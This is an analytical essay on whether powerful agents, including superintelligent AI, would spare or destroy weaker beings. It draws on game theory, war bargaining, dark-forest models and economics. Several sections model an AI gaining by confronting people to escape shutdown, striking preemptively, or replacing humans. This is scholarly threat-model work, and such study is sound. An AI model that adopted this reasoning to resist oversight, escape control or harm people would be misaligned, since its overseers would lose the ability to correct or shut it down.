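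The argument shows that such an agent would always prefer slightly more resources to slightly fewer, but not how strong that preference would be. The strength of the preference determines whether the agent takes the planet's light when doing so has a downside.

### The last billionth

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it. A *bounded* utility function has an upper limit. Utility can keep rising toward that limit without reaching it, so an agent with bounded utility may still be insatiable.

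Whether an agent's utility function is bounded makes no difference if taking uses up only the same resource it yields. If an agent can spend one unit of energy and get two back, it will do so as long as it prefers more energy to less. The shape of the utility function matters when taking puts at risk something the agent already has.

Suppose the builders hold all the resources they can reach except the last billionth, which belongs to an inhabited planet. Taking it carries a 1 in 10 billion chance of an accident that destroys everything they have. Let *x* be the share of reachable resources they hold. The table compares what three kinds of builders would gain from the last billionth with what they would expect to lose through the accident. Each row uses different units, so gains and losses can only be compared within a row.

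| Utility of holding a share *x* | Gain from the last billionth | Expected loss from the accident | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (constant returns) | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Take it |
| ln(1 + 100*x*) (diminishing returns, no ceiling) | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Take it |
| *x*/(*x* + 0.01) (ceiling of 1) | 9.8 × 10⁻¹² | 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | Leave it |

The builders in the last row are insatiable, since they would always prefer a larger share, but they leave the planet alone because the expected loss from taking it is ten times the gain. They don't care about anyone on it, so if better technology cut the chance of an accident to 1 in a trillion, they would take the last billionth too.

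The middle row is relevant to a more hopeful theory. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, suggests that advanced civilisations may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, which could explain why nobody has seen any. He cites findings that human well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Logarithmic returns make the last billionth worth much less than the first, but in the example they aren't enough to save the planet. Findings about human well-being are also weak evidence about an agent that wants something it can count, such as computers or copies of itself, and may value the thousandth as much as the first.

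An insatiable preference can also be weak if it is one among many satiable ones. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI with motives that are 90 per cent satisfiable with few resources and 10 per cent ambitious. Once the first kind are satisfied, only the ambitious motives give it a reason to seek more. But it still has reason not to risk what satisfies the others, so Redwood expects it to be much more afraid of getting caught than a purely ambitious AI. In the example of the last billionth, builders with constant returns would accept a risk of up to 1 in a billion. If only a tenth of their utility came from that insatiable preference and the rest was already satisfied, they would accept at most 1 in 10 billion.

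### Certainty and permanent defence

The argument from uncertainty goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* explains that an agent whose goal is to have only ten paperclips can always improve its chances of really having ten by checking again. Making the goal an exact number doesn't help. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes Bostrom's case of an AI whose goal is to have exactly a million paperclips. The AI puts more and more resources into computing whether it has succeeded, until it may have used up everything.

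Certainty has limited value, though, because no probability can exceed 1. An agent already sure of success to within one part in a trillion can gain at most a trillionth of the goal's value from further checking. Vallstrom's formula for duplicated safeguards gives the probability that at least one of *n* safeguards works as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if each works independently with probability *p*. When *p* is 0.9, the second safeguard adds 9 percentage points and the tenth adds less than a billionth. If the safeguards share a fault, such as a mistaken idea of what a paperclip is, extra copies add even less. An agent with anything else to lose will soon find that checking isn't worth it, but an agent with nothing else to do and nothing to risk has no reason to stop.

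Permanent defence is harder to dismiss, because how much is enough depends on the attacker. Suppose the builders' chance of keeping what they have equals their strength divided by the combined strength of themselves and a rival. Against an equal rival, the last billionth of their strength adds 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to that chance, while the risk of the accident described above subtracts only 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so they would take the planet's resources. Against a rival a thousand times weaker, the last billionth adds only about 10⁻¹², and the accident risk easily outweighs it. Builders who don't know how strong distant aliens might be have to guess which case they are in.

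Only very patient builders would worry about attackers so far in the future. A loss a million years away counts for practically nothing at a discount factor of 0.999 a year, but at 0.999999 it counts for more than a third of the same loss today. Impatience also makes distant resources less attractive, but it leaves the nearest ones at almost full value. At a tenth of the speed of light, the trip to Proxima Centauri takes 42.5 years, so builders with a discount factor of 0.9 would value something there at about 1 per cent of the same thing at home. They might decide not to travel to other stars but still take the light that reaches a neighbouring planet.

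An agent that could have enough would gain nothing from the last billionth of the available resources, but it might need a whole star system or galaxy to have enough. The supplement also says that an agent may do damage before it is satisfied, if stripping the planet it starts on is the simplest way to get what it wants.

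## The weaker being as a threat

A powerful agent that has no use for a planet's resources may still fear what the inhabitants could do to it one day, and attack them for that reason alone. Such an attack needs explaining, because fighting destroys things both sides value, and they could avoid that loss by agreeing in advance to the outcome that fighting would have produced.

### Why rational parties fight

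Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that two states would both prefer to war. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 10 units, each would lose 1 unit by fighting, whoever won, and the stronger side would win with probability 0.95. Fighting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 units to the stronger side and 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 to the weaker. Both sides do better than they would by fighting if the weaker side keeps less than 1.5 units of the prize and hands over the rest.

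Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might miss such a deal. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and has reason to exaggerate or hide them. Suppose the weaker side has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.4, while the stronger side still puts its chance at 0.95. The weaker side now expects 3 units from fighting and the stronger side expects 8.5, and no division of 10 units can give them both that much. The weaker side could reveal the weapon, but then the stronger side might find a way to disable it.

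The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. States have no court above them to make them keep their word. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over prizes nobody can divide, such as a holy site, are also commitment problems rather than a separate reason. The two sides could draw lots for the site, but the loser might not give it up.

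These conditions make war possible but not certain. According to *War Is in the Error Term*, explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

Commitment problems become severe when the weaker side is growing. Suppose the prize now yields 1 unit every period and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so holding it forever is again worth 10 units. If they fight, each side loses 1 unit once, and the winner keeps the prize for good. The stronger side would win with probability 0.95 if it attacked now, but only 0.5 if it attacked in any later period.

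Attacking now is worth 8.5 units to the stronger side, as before. If the stronger side keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 unit in the first period, which is the whole prize for that period. After that, the weaker side could expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units from fighting and will not settle for less, so the stronger side can have at most 6. Those 6 units are a period away, so they are worth 5.4 today. Peace is worth at most 1 + 5.4 = 6.4 units, so the stronger side attacks.

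The weaker side would do better to promise that it will never ask for more than a small share. But once it became stronger, it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the stronger side knows this in advance.

If the stronger side's later chance of winning is still 0.9, the weaker side can expect 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 units from fighting, so it cannot credibly threaten to fight. The stronger side can keep the whole prize forever, so peace can be worth up to 10 units to it, and an attack would only waste some of the prize. With these figures, attacking is better than waiting only if the later chance falls below about 0.73. The stronger side therefore has a motive for a preventive attack only if the weaker being may catch up.

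How fast the weaker side catches up also matters. If the stronger side's chance of winning fell from 0.95 to 0.5 in equal steps over ten periods, it could keep the whole prize until the last step. Peace would then be worth up to 8.6 units, slightly more than attacking. If the chance stayed at 0.95 for ten periods and then dropped suddenly, waiting and attacking just before the drop would be worth even more, about 9.4 units. The stronger side can therefore keep a long peace with a growing neighbour and still plan to attack it later.

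The more patient the stronger side is, the more reason it has to attack. In the original example, with a discount factor of 0.99, attacking is worth 94 units and peace is worth at most 51.5. With a discount factor of 0.5, attacking is worth 0.9 and peace at most 2, so the stronger side would leave its neighbour alone even though it expected the neighbour to catch up.

All these figures include a substantial loss from war for the stronger side, but an agent that can override others with little effort may lose almost nothing by fighting. Suppose each side would lose only 0.01 units in a war and the stronger side is now certain to win. At a discount factor of 0.9, attacking now is worthwhile even if its chance of winning would later fall only to 99.7 per cent. The waste of war gives states a reason to settle, but it protects a weaker being less as the difference in power grows. If the stronger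 side will always be certain to win, peace is still the better choice, but only by 0.01 units.

### People as builders of a rival

Soares argues that people could be a threat to a superintelligence even if they had no chance against it on their own. Having built one superintelligence, they might build another that could threaten the first. He thinks the first would probably find it easier to take people apart than to build everything to withstand whatever they produced next.

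The argument supplies the condition missing from the preventive-attack example. People might have almost no power for centuries, and then one successful project could quickly change the balance. A superintelligence could not rely on a promise never to attempt the project, because people alive today cannot bind their descendants, or even each other.

Soares's argument is strongest soon after the first superintelligence appears, when a second might still catch up. If the first doubled its resources every year, a rival that started from the same point ten years later and grew at the same rate would have about a thousandth as much. The rival would also have to start where the first could watch it. But no agent can keep doubling forever. If technology has a ceiling, a latecomer may eventually know as much as the first, even if it never controls as much matter and energy.

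Soares compares killing people with defending against anything they might build. A superintelligence could also let people live but stop them from building dangerous machines, though that would be a form of control. Which option takes the least effort depends on how closely the superintelligence would have to watch people, and Soares doesn't estimate this.

### War between people and AI systems of similar power

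In Soares's scenario, people are already the weaker side. At an earlier stage, they might be the stronger side, facing a growing rival that they could still defeat. The philosopher Simon Goldstein studies that stage in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025). He considers AI systems that have roughly as much power as people, can anticipate what others will do, and have aims that conflict with people's. He applies Fearon's model to these systems and expects both of the model's causes of war to be unusually strong.

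Private information would be a problem because nobody could easily estimate who would win. Developers measure AI systems with tests, but a test score doesn't translate into a chance of victory. A war might be about control of information and networks, and there are no earlier wars of that kind to learn from. Biological weapons might not affect machines. Two equally uncertain sides could still make a deal, but Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would reach different estimates because they analyse information differently. People might also see no need to bargain because they assume that AI systems will always be docile.

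The commitment problem would come from growth in AI systems' abilities. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities have appeared suddenly. AI systems might also improve themselves. People would then be like the stronger side in the example, able to win now but expecting to lose later. The AI systems might foresee an attack by people and strike first. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, so he regards sudden gains as the most dangerous. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who wrote in 1987 that the motive for preventive war is much weaker when the challenger has limited room to grow.

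A deal might itself change the balance of power. AI systems would become weaker if they agreed to let people switch them off, and people would lose relative power if they let AI systems improve themselves even a little. Goldstein compares this to a dispute between states over high ground that would give its holder a military advantage. Neither side can give up part of what is in dispute without weakening its position in later bargaining.

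Goldstein also asks whether a war would stay limited. In one of his examples, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human enemies sometimes limit a war by observing a boundary that both recognise, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, so the two sides might find no boundary that both had reason to respect.

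His proposals include better measurement of what AI systems can do, a cap on improvements, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions. He does not extend the model to systems far stronger than people. A person who steps on an anthill does not need to bargain with the ants, because the conflict does the person almost no harm. War as Fearon describes it is therefore mainly a danger while two parties are close in power or one is about to overtake the other. If they avoid war during that period, the side that ends up far stronger will no longer need a settlement to protect it, though the weaker side may need one more than before.

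### Escaping the off-switch

Even a party that could not win a war may be able to switch the other side off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI system in that position would gain by seizing control. The system earns *r* units every period that it runs. While people are in charge, they shut it down for good with probability *s* in each period. It can instead confront them, which costs *C* units and one period's earnings but removes the risk of shutdown forever. Confronting them is the better choice when

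δ*r*/(1 − δ) − *C* > *r*/(1 − δ(1 − *s*)).

Suppose *r* is 1 and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per period. For a system with a discount factor of 0.99, confrontation is worth 99 − *C* units and cooperation is worth about 50, so the system gains by confronting people if *C* is below about 49. With a factor of 0.9, confrontation is worth 9 − *C* and cooperation about 9.2, so the system would cooperate even if *C* were zero and confrontation lost it only one period.

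Saklakov also considers what people would do if they could make the same calculation. If the AI system would lose nothing by confronting them, they have reason to shut it down first, so no peaceful arrangement is stable. In his model, only a system with suitable aims would lose by confrontation, so peace can last only with such a system.

The condition describes only the system's incentives. Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds, that people never change the probability of shutdown in response to the system's behavior, and that the system either acts at once or never does. A real system might fail, or might gain by waiting until success was more likely. Under the formula, once people can no longer shut the system down, *s* is 0 and cooperation is worth 100 units to the patient system, more than the 99 it could get even from a confrontation that carried no penalty. In the model,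 the system therefore has a reason to escape people's control but no reason to harm them afterward.

### Strangers in a dark forest

Unlike people and the AI systems they build, two civilisations that had only just detected each other might know almost nothing about each other. The "dark forest" argument, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel *The Dark Forest*, holds that each should then destroy the other at once. The novel's two axioms are that survival is a civilisation's primary need, and that civilisations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. The novel adds a "chain of suspicion", in which neither side can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes *it* to be peaceful, and so on. It also adds a "technological explosion", in which a backward civilisation may leap ahead in less time than it takes to exchange messages.

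*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) reconstructs the argument in game theory and shows that the axioms alone do not lead to the conclusion. Two civilisations can put survival first, share a finite universe and still live in peace if they can verify each other's intentions, enforce a treaty or easily survive an attack. The formal model does not include finite matter. The result depends on uncertainty about what a stranger will do and on how often a strike succeeds.

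Let *q* be the probability that a strike destroys its target and *f* the probability that the stranger will strike. A civilisation that waits is destroyed with probability *fq*. A civilisation that strikes is destroyed only if its strike fails and the return strike succeeds, which has probability (1 − *q*)*q*. If the effort of striking is negligible compared with the loss from extinction, striking is safer whenever *f* is greater than 1 − *q*. This threshold is 10 per cent if strikes succeed nine times out of ten, and 50 per cent if they succeed half the time.

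Suppose that a tenth of all civilisations are hostile and strike everyone they meet, and that strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, so that a peaceful civilisation does best to strike when it thinks the chance of being struck is above 30 per cent. If all the other peaceful civilisations hold back, that chance is 10 per cent and it does best to hold back too. If they all strike, it does best to strike. Either pattern can therefore sustain itself, though all the peaceful civilisations would prefer to hold back. But a civilisation that thought a peaceful stranger equally likely to strike or hold back would put its chance of being struck at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent, and strike. In general, when the effort of striking is negligible, striking is the safer bet if *q*, the chance that a strike succeeds, is greater than half the share of civilisations that are not hostile. In this example,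 half that share is 45 per cent.

The chain of suspicion adds less to the argument than it seems to. Ou shows that some peaceful civilisations must be willing to strike at almost any level of fear for each round of worrying about the other side's worries to raise the danger, from 10 per cent to 19, then 27, and eventually to certainty. In the example, all peaceful civilisations strike only when the danger reaches 30 per cent, so none strikes at 10 per cent and the chain stops at once.

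The argument for hiding needs much weaker assumptions than the argument for striking. It requires only that some civilisations are hostile, that broadcasting makes a civilisation easier to find, and that extinction is bad enough. But hiding does little to help a planet inside another civilisation's swarm, because the swarm's builders already know where it is.

### When the strangers are unequal

Ou's formula gives both sides the same chance of a successful strike. He also simulated civilisations that differ in size, grow, sometimes leap ahead and use an extended version of the formula to decide whether to strike. Those that were not inherently hostile struck 68 per cent of the civilisations they found that were at least five times smaller than themselves, 1 per cent of their peers and none that were larger. They struck about as often when the simulation contained no hostile civilisations.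 Attacks on smaller civilisations were nearly certain to succeed, and the targets could do little in return.

These results depend on settings that Ou chose. In the runs just described, the effort of a strike was equivalent to 0.05 per cent of the loss from extinction, and civilisations typically struck 36 per cent of those they found. Raising the effort to 5 per cent reduced that share to 1 per cent, while removing sudden technological leaps instead reduced it to 18 per cent. In a separate simulation, newcomers copied the behaviour of survivors, and striking almost died out under the standard settings. Most targets there had never detected their attacker, so striking them prevented few attacks and exposed the attacker to retaliation.

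*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) reports a similar danger in simulations of civilisations. In a Hobbesian trap, two parties attack because each fears that the other will. The simulated civilisations formed beliefs about one another and, at the highest level of reasoning, about one another's beliefs. Those that cared only about themselves always ended up in frequent wars. Even those that counted destroying others as a loss could attack a growing neighbour if they were unsure of its intentions.

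Kuusela and Roy assume that an attack arrives instantly and always destroys a weaker target. These conditions are nearly ideal for a preventive attack, so the simulations cannot be used to estimate how often such conditions occur. But they show that caring somewhat about others may not be enough to prevent an attack, because an agent holds back only if the moral loss from attacking outweighs the danger it thinks it would remove.

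### Agents that nobody has detected

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike first and found that ten assume a fixed and known set of players. One of the ten is a Bayesian model by Kwan Hong Tan, in which a civilisation that has detected a signal strikes if the probability it assigns to the sender being dangerous reaches a threshold that depends on the two parties' circumstances. The model deliberately leaves out all other civilisations. Tan also built a simulation in which civilisations enter and leave a galaxy, and concluded that a dark forest arises only under some conditions.

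Dam examines how much an unseen party could change the answer. In one example, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack it in every later period. Counting only the neighbour, the agent can expect to be present for 2.63 of three periods in all if it strikes, and for 1.91 if it does nothing. This comparison leaves out an unseen agent, which might punish the strike or might have destroyed the neighbour anyway. Dam proves that striking remains the better choice, *whatever else* the agent believes, only if the agent puts the probability of an unseen agent intervening at 44.5 per cent or less. With two hundred later periods, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent, because an unseen agent has much more time to help or harm.

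The result matters for long timescales, but it does not support restraint. Above the limit, some beliefs about unseen agents favour a different choice and others still favour striking. The limit for doing nothing also falls towards zero as the future gets longer. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it first. The agent is then slightly less likely to be there when a stronger enemy's attack would land, so the stronger enemy chooses another target. The agent can expect to be present for 4.87 of seven periods if it strikes, against 1.97 if it does nothing.

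Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest many others that nobody has detected. If so many exist close together, something may be preventing them from destroying one another, and there would be less need to strike first. How far this protects a weaker being depends on what prevents the attacks. Fear of retaliation, for example, would mainly protect those who can retaliate or have friends who would.

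### Survivors and witnesses

The ability to do harm that makes a weaker being a threat to a powerful agent also lets it retaliate if attacked, as Korhonen (2013) points out in *MAD with aliens?*. The title refers to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack if the other could destroy it in return. Destroying the inhabitants of a planet adds nothing to a civilisation's security if they can never harm it. If they can, an attack that fails to destroy them completely may provoke the harm it was meant to prevent.

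Some weaker beings could do great harm. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne spacecraft hitting a planet at half the speed of light would release the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT. Two such craft would match his estimate of the world's nuclear stockpile. A civilisation that lives on one planet therefore has more to fear from its neighbours than one with many scattered homes. Builders whose collectors filled a wide region around a star could lose a few to such an impact with little effect.

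Korhonen's attacker would have to identify every important target, hit them all, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid intervention by anyone else. Even if it were 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of something going wrong would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would be about 34 per cent. For comparison, he estimates that the threat of losing between 1 and 10 per cent of everything has been enough to deter nuclear powers.

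Distance makes each step harder. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. The victims might have founded colonies by then. An apparently backward civilisation could also be a decoy, set up by a stronger one to find out who attacks.

A few survivors might be enough to renew the danger. Korhonen says that 5,000 people could become seven billion in little more than 700 years at a growth rate of 1 per cent a year. It would actually take about 1,400 years at that rate, or 700 at 2 per cent, but either period is short for an agent that plans for millions of years. An attacker could leave machines behind to hunt for survivors, but would then have to keep them running.

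The Cold War offers some support for his view that fear of a future threat does not have to lead to an attack. In 1954 a study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace. The United States did not carry it out. Korhonen mentions moral and political objections, but also the near certainty that some Soviet warheads would get through. Weaker beings usually lack that ability to retaliate.

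Korhonen's argument is most convincing for civilisations separated by light-years. Builders who share a star system with an inhabited planet could watch it continuously, with a delay of minutes, and count every spacecraft that left. They could strike long before the inhabitants had colonies. Korhonen himself remarks that an attacker would be making a serious mistake if it waited until its victim had developed advanced technology. For such neighbours, the case against attacking rests mainly on the claim that a safe agent has little need to attack. That claim holds only while the agent is confident that it will stay safe, and even a very slight doubt can undermine it when the agent would lose almost nothing by attacking.

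### Showing that one is harmless

A weaker being might reduce the fear by showing that it wants only its own safety. Andrew Kydd argued in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) that states which seek only security can make this known, and so need not fight one another. A state has to show it through an action that an aggressor would lose too much by imitating, because an aggressor would also claim to be peaceful.

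Ou gives a condition under which disarming reveals a state's aims. Suppose that either kind of state gains 5 units from being trusted. If a peaceful state loses 3 units by giving up its long-range weapons, but an aggressor loses 8 because it also gives up its conquests, only the peaceful state will disarm, and its neighbours can infer its aims. If the aggressor lost only 4 units, both kinds would disarm and their neighbours would learn nothing.

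Such signals may also stop working once a conflict has begun. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two groups whose members are replaced over generations and remember little of the past. Costly messages can prevent unnecessary wars between the groups, but they can also prolong a stalemate once violence has started. If the messages are public, the groups typically settle into either lasting peace or lasting conflict.

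Kydd's argument addresses uncertainty about what others want now. A preventive attack can be rational even without that uncertainty, because the attacker fears what its neighbour will be able to do later. The inhabitants of a planet might convince the builders of a swarm that nobody alive wishes them harm, but the builders could still wonder about the inhabitants' descendants in a thousand years. To settle that question, the inhabitants would have to send a signal that limits what their descendants can do, for example by giving up an irreplaceable material needed for weapons.

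## The weaker being as an ally or trading partner

A weaker being that gives up its weapons to reassure a powerful neighbour also loses whatever protection they provided, so the neighbour needs some other reason to spare it. The usual suggestion is that the weaker being will be worth more alive, as a trading partner or as an ally against someone else. Economics gives this some support, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything.

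### Comparative advantage

The principle behind trade with a weaker being is comparative advantage, which economists credit to David Ricardo. Each side gains by specialising in whatever it gives up least to make. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| Country | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
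|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. Suppose Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 Freedonian buns. Both countries still end up with 30 of each, and both work less than they would have without trading.

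This would still be true if Freedonia were a thousand times faster at both jobs, but it would then gain 3.6 seconds instead of an hour. Arranging the swap could easily take longer than that.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the theorem assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Ricardo compares trading with Sylvania to not trading with it, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. If Sylvania's fields would save Freedonia two hours and Freedonia could seize them without effort, it would gain more by seizing them than by trading. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans could have benefited from trade with Native Americans, but Native American labour was not necessarily worth more to them than Native American land.

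Suppose a field yields 10 units of food a year when a Sylvanian family works it, and the family needs 6 of them to live. A Freedonian machine could get 100 units from the same field. If the family owns the field and can enforce its claim, it can rent the field out and live well without working. If it cannot, Freedonia compares the 4 units it could collect from the family with the 100 it could get by evicting them. The family's labour is equally productive in both cases, so its protection comes from its enforceable title to the field.

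People might hope to trade with a superintelligence for the Earth's share of sunlight, which Yudkowsky earlier compared to $77 of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He likens this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Arnault would have to value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the light to make something worth more to the superintelligence than anything it could make with the light itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

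### A ruler with a stake in its subjects

To argue that trade will protect weaker beings, one has to show that a powerful agent would gain more from trading with them than from taking what they live on. The economist Henry Thompson comes closest to showing this in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc that people own. He starts with people in a fairly strong position and then weakens it in stages.

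At first, people can punish theft with fines, limits on electricity or the loss of internet access. The AI would rather steal than trade if it could avoid punishment, but it would rather trade than be punished. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by doing so than by tolerating it. If a theft loses them 10 units and punishing it loses them 4, the threat is credible and the AI trades. If punishing it would lose them 15, they will tolerate the theft, and the AI can predict this, so it steals. People are not yet weaker beings in the strict sense at this stage, because they can still stop the AI from interfering with them.

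Thompson then supposes that the AI can't be punished but has equally strong rivals, and that each AI is the only thief in its own territory. If one AI takes everything, people can move part of their zinc production to another's territory. A patient AI will therefore take only some of the zinc and leave people enough to make them stay. But the threat to leave works only if some rival would take less and people can reach it. The inhabitants of a planet inside a swarm could hardly move the planet, and the swarm's builders could turn back any ships the inhabitants tried to leave in.

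In the next stage, the AI has no rivals and people have nowhere to flee. The AI is now restrained by an "encompassing interest", an idea Thompson takes from the economist Mancur Olson. Because the AI can take a share of everything people produce, it loses when they produce less. Let *S* be what it gets by seizing everything at once. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so in each later period only a small amount *s* is left to seize. Let *T* be what the AI can take in every period if it leaves people enough to keep them producing. *S* is larger than *T*, which is larger than *s*.

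With a discount factor δ, seizing everything is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), and taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5, the AI taxes when 95δ is at least 70, so the discount factor δ must be at least about 0.74. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 units and seizing everything is worth 145. With a factor of 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and seizing everything is worth 105.

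Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies ahead of it. He adds that it might even limit its own power, for example with a fixed tax schedule, so that people would dare to produce more. If a promise to take no more than 30 per cent raised output from 75 units to 120, the AI would collect 36 units, compared with 30 units if it took 40 per cent of 75. The AI would still face a commitment problem, because nobody could hold it to the promise.

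Even if all this is right, Thompson's patient ruler takes part of what people make in every period and gives nothing in return, so it does not leave them alone. In his ranking, the AI gains least from trade, so once people can no longer punish it, it never trades. Thompson accepts that enslavement fits the model too. A rational slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they raised output, which Thompson describes as a shield against gratuitous cruelty.

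### Replacing the subjects

Thompson's ruler can live off people or ruin them, but it cannot replace them. Suppose it could clear people off their land and install machines that earned it 50 units a period, starting in the next period. Installing the machines would take 200 units once, and the ruler would also seize the 100 units that people have now. The table gives the value of each policy in today's units, with the other figures unchanged.

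| Discount factor | Seize everything | Tax | Seize everything and replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 60 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 195 | 600 | 850 |

A ruler with a discount factor below about 0.74 robs people, one between 0.74 and about 0.87 taxes them, and one above 0.87 replaces them. Patience protects people in Thompson's model, but here too much of it is fatal to them, because a patient ruler will make a large effort now for a better income later. If replacing people took no effort, the ruler would do better by replacing them than by taxing them, whatever its discount factor. It would get 100 units instead of 30 in the first period and 50 instead of 30 in each later period.

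Thompson says that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. The figures above show that a far-sighted AI can also be dangerous if it has a better use for people's resources. If the machines earned only 25 units a period and still took 200 to install, the AI would never replace people, however patient it was. So the model's optimistic conclusion depends on whether people yield more than the best alternative use of whatever they occupy.

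Thompson suggests in a footnote that an AI that was better than people at making zinc might still leave the work to them, because it could have more valuable uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering. This argument also relies on comparative advantage, so Yudkowsky's objection applies. Comparative advantage gives people's labour some value, but it does not show that the labour is worth more than the land they occupy. A superintelligence would also not have to choose between making zinc and engineering if it could build a simple machine to make the zinc.

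People might still be hard to replace for a while. An AI that depended on human technicians to repair its power stations would lose far more than 200 units by getting rid of them too early. But this dependence would give it a reason to develop better repair machines, and would protect the technicians only until it had them.

### Too poor to rob

So far, Thompson's AI has only been able to trade with people, steal or skim from them, or tax them. Letting it ignore them would make no difference as long as it earned more by taxing them than by turning its attention elsewhere.

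Ignoring people is possible only in the last version of the model, in which the AI has a single chance to deal with them. Thompson bases this version on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. People move first, choosing whether to produce a large surplus of zinc or only as much as they need. The AI steals any surplus, but if people don't produce one, there is so little to steal that the AI would do better to spend its energy on something else.

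The AI may still want more zinc. It cannot steal zinc that people haven't produced yet, but it can pay them in advance and collect the zinc later. Suppose ignoring people is worth 10 units to it and a completed trade is worth 20, but the trade takes one period. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 10/20, or 0.5. If it is less patient, it ignores them.

In the full model, the AI leaves people alone only when they are too poor to be worth robbing and it is too impatient to pay in advance. Their poverty protects them only if their land is also worthless to the AI. Thompson's AI wants zinc that people have already made, but the builders of a Dyson swarm might want the sunlight that falls on even the poorest farm. Threatening to stop production works only if the AI cannot force people to work, and an agent that can easily override their choices probably could.

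Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to pay. The inhabitants of a planet whose oceans were about to boil would offer the swarm's builders everything they had. But self-sufficient builders would have little use for it, and if they did want something, they could take it without cooling the planet in return.

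### Contracts instead of conflict

The people Thompson describes have few moves against a superintelligence. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) analyses a game in which the two sides are closer in power. It is played between humanity and an AI of very roughly human ability whose goals conflict with people's. Each side can either attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely.

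| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for people |
| AI ignores people | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for people | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off ignoring each other than fighting, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other side does nothing, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000.

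Salib and Goldstein blame the law for much of the problem. Legally, an AI is the property of the company that developed it, so any time it spends on its own goals is a loss to the company. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Like Thompson's ruler, people then have a better use for the resources that the AI occupies. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

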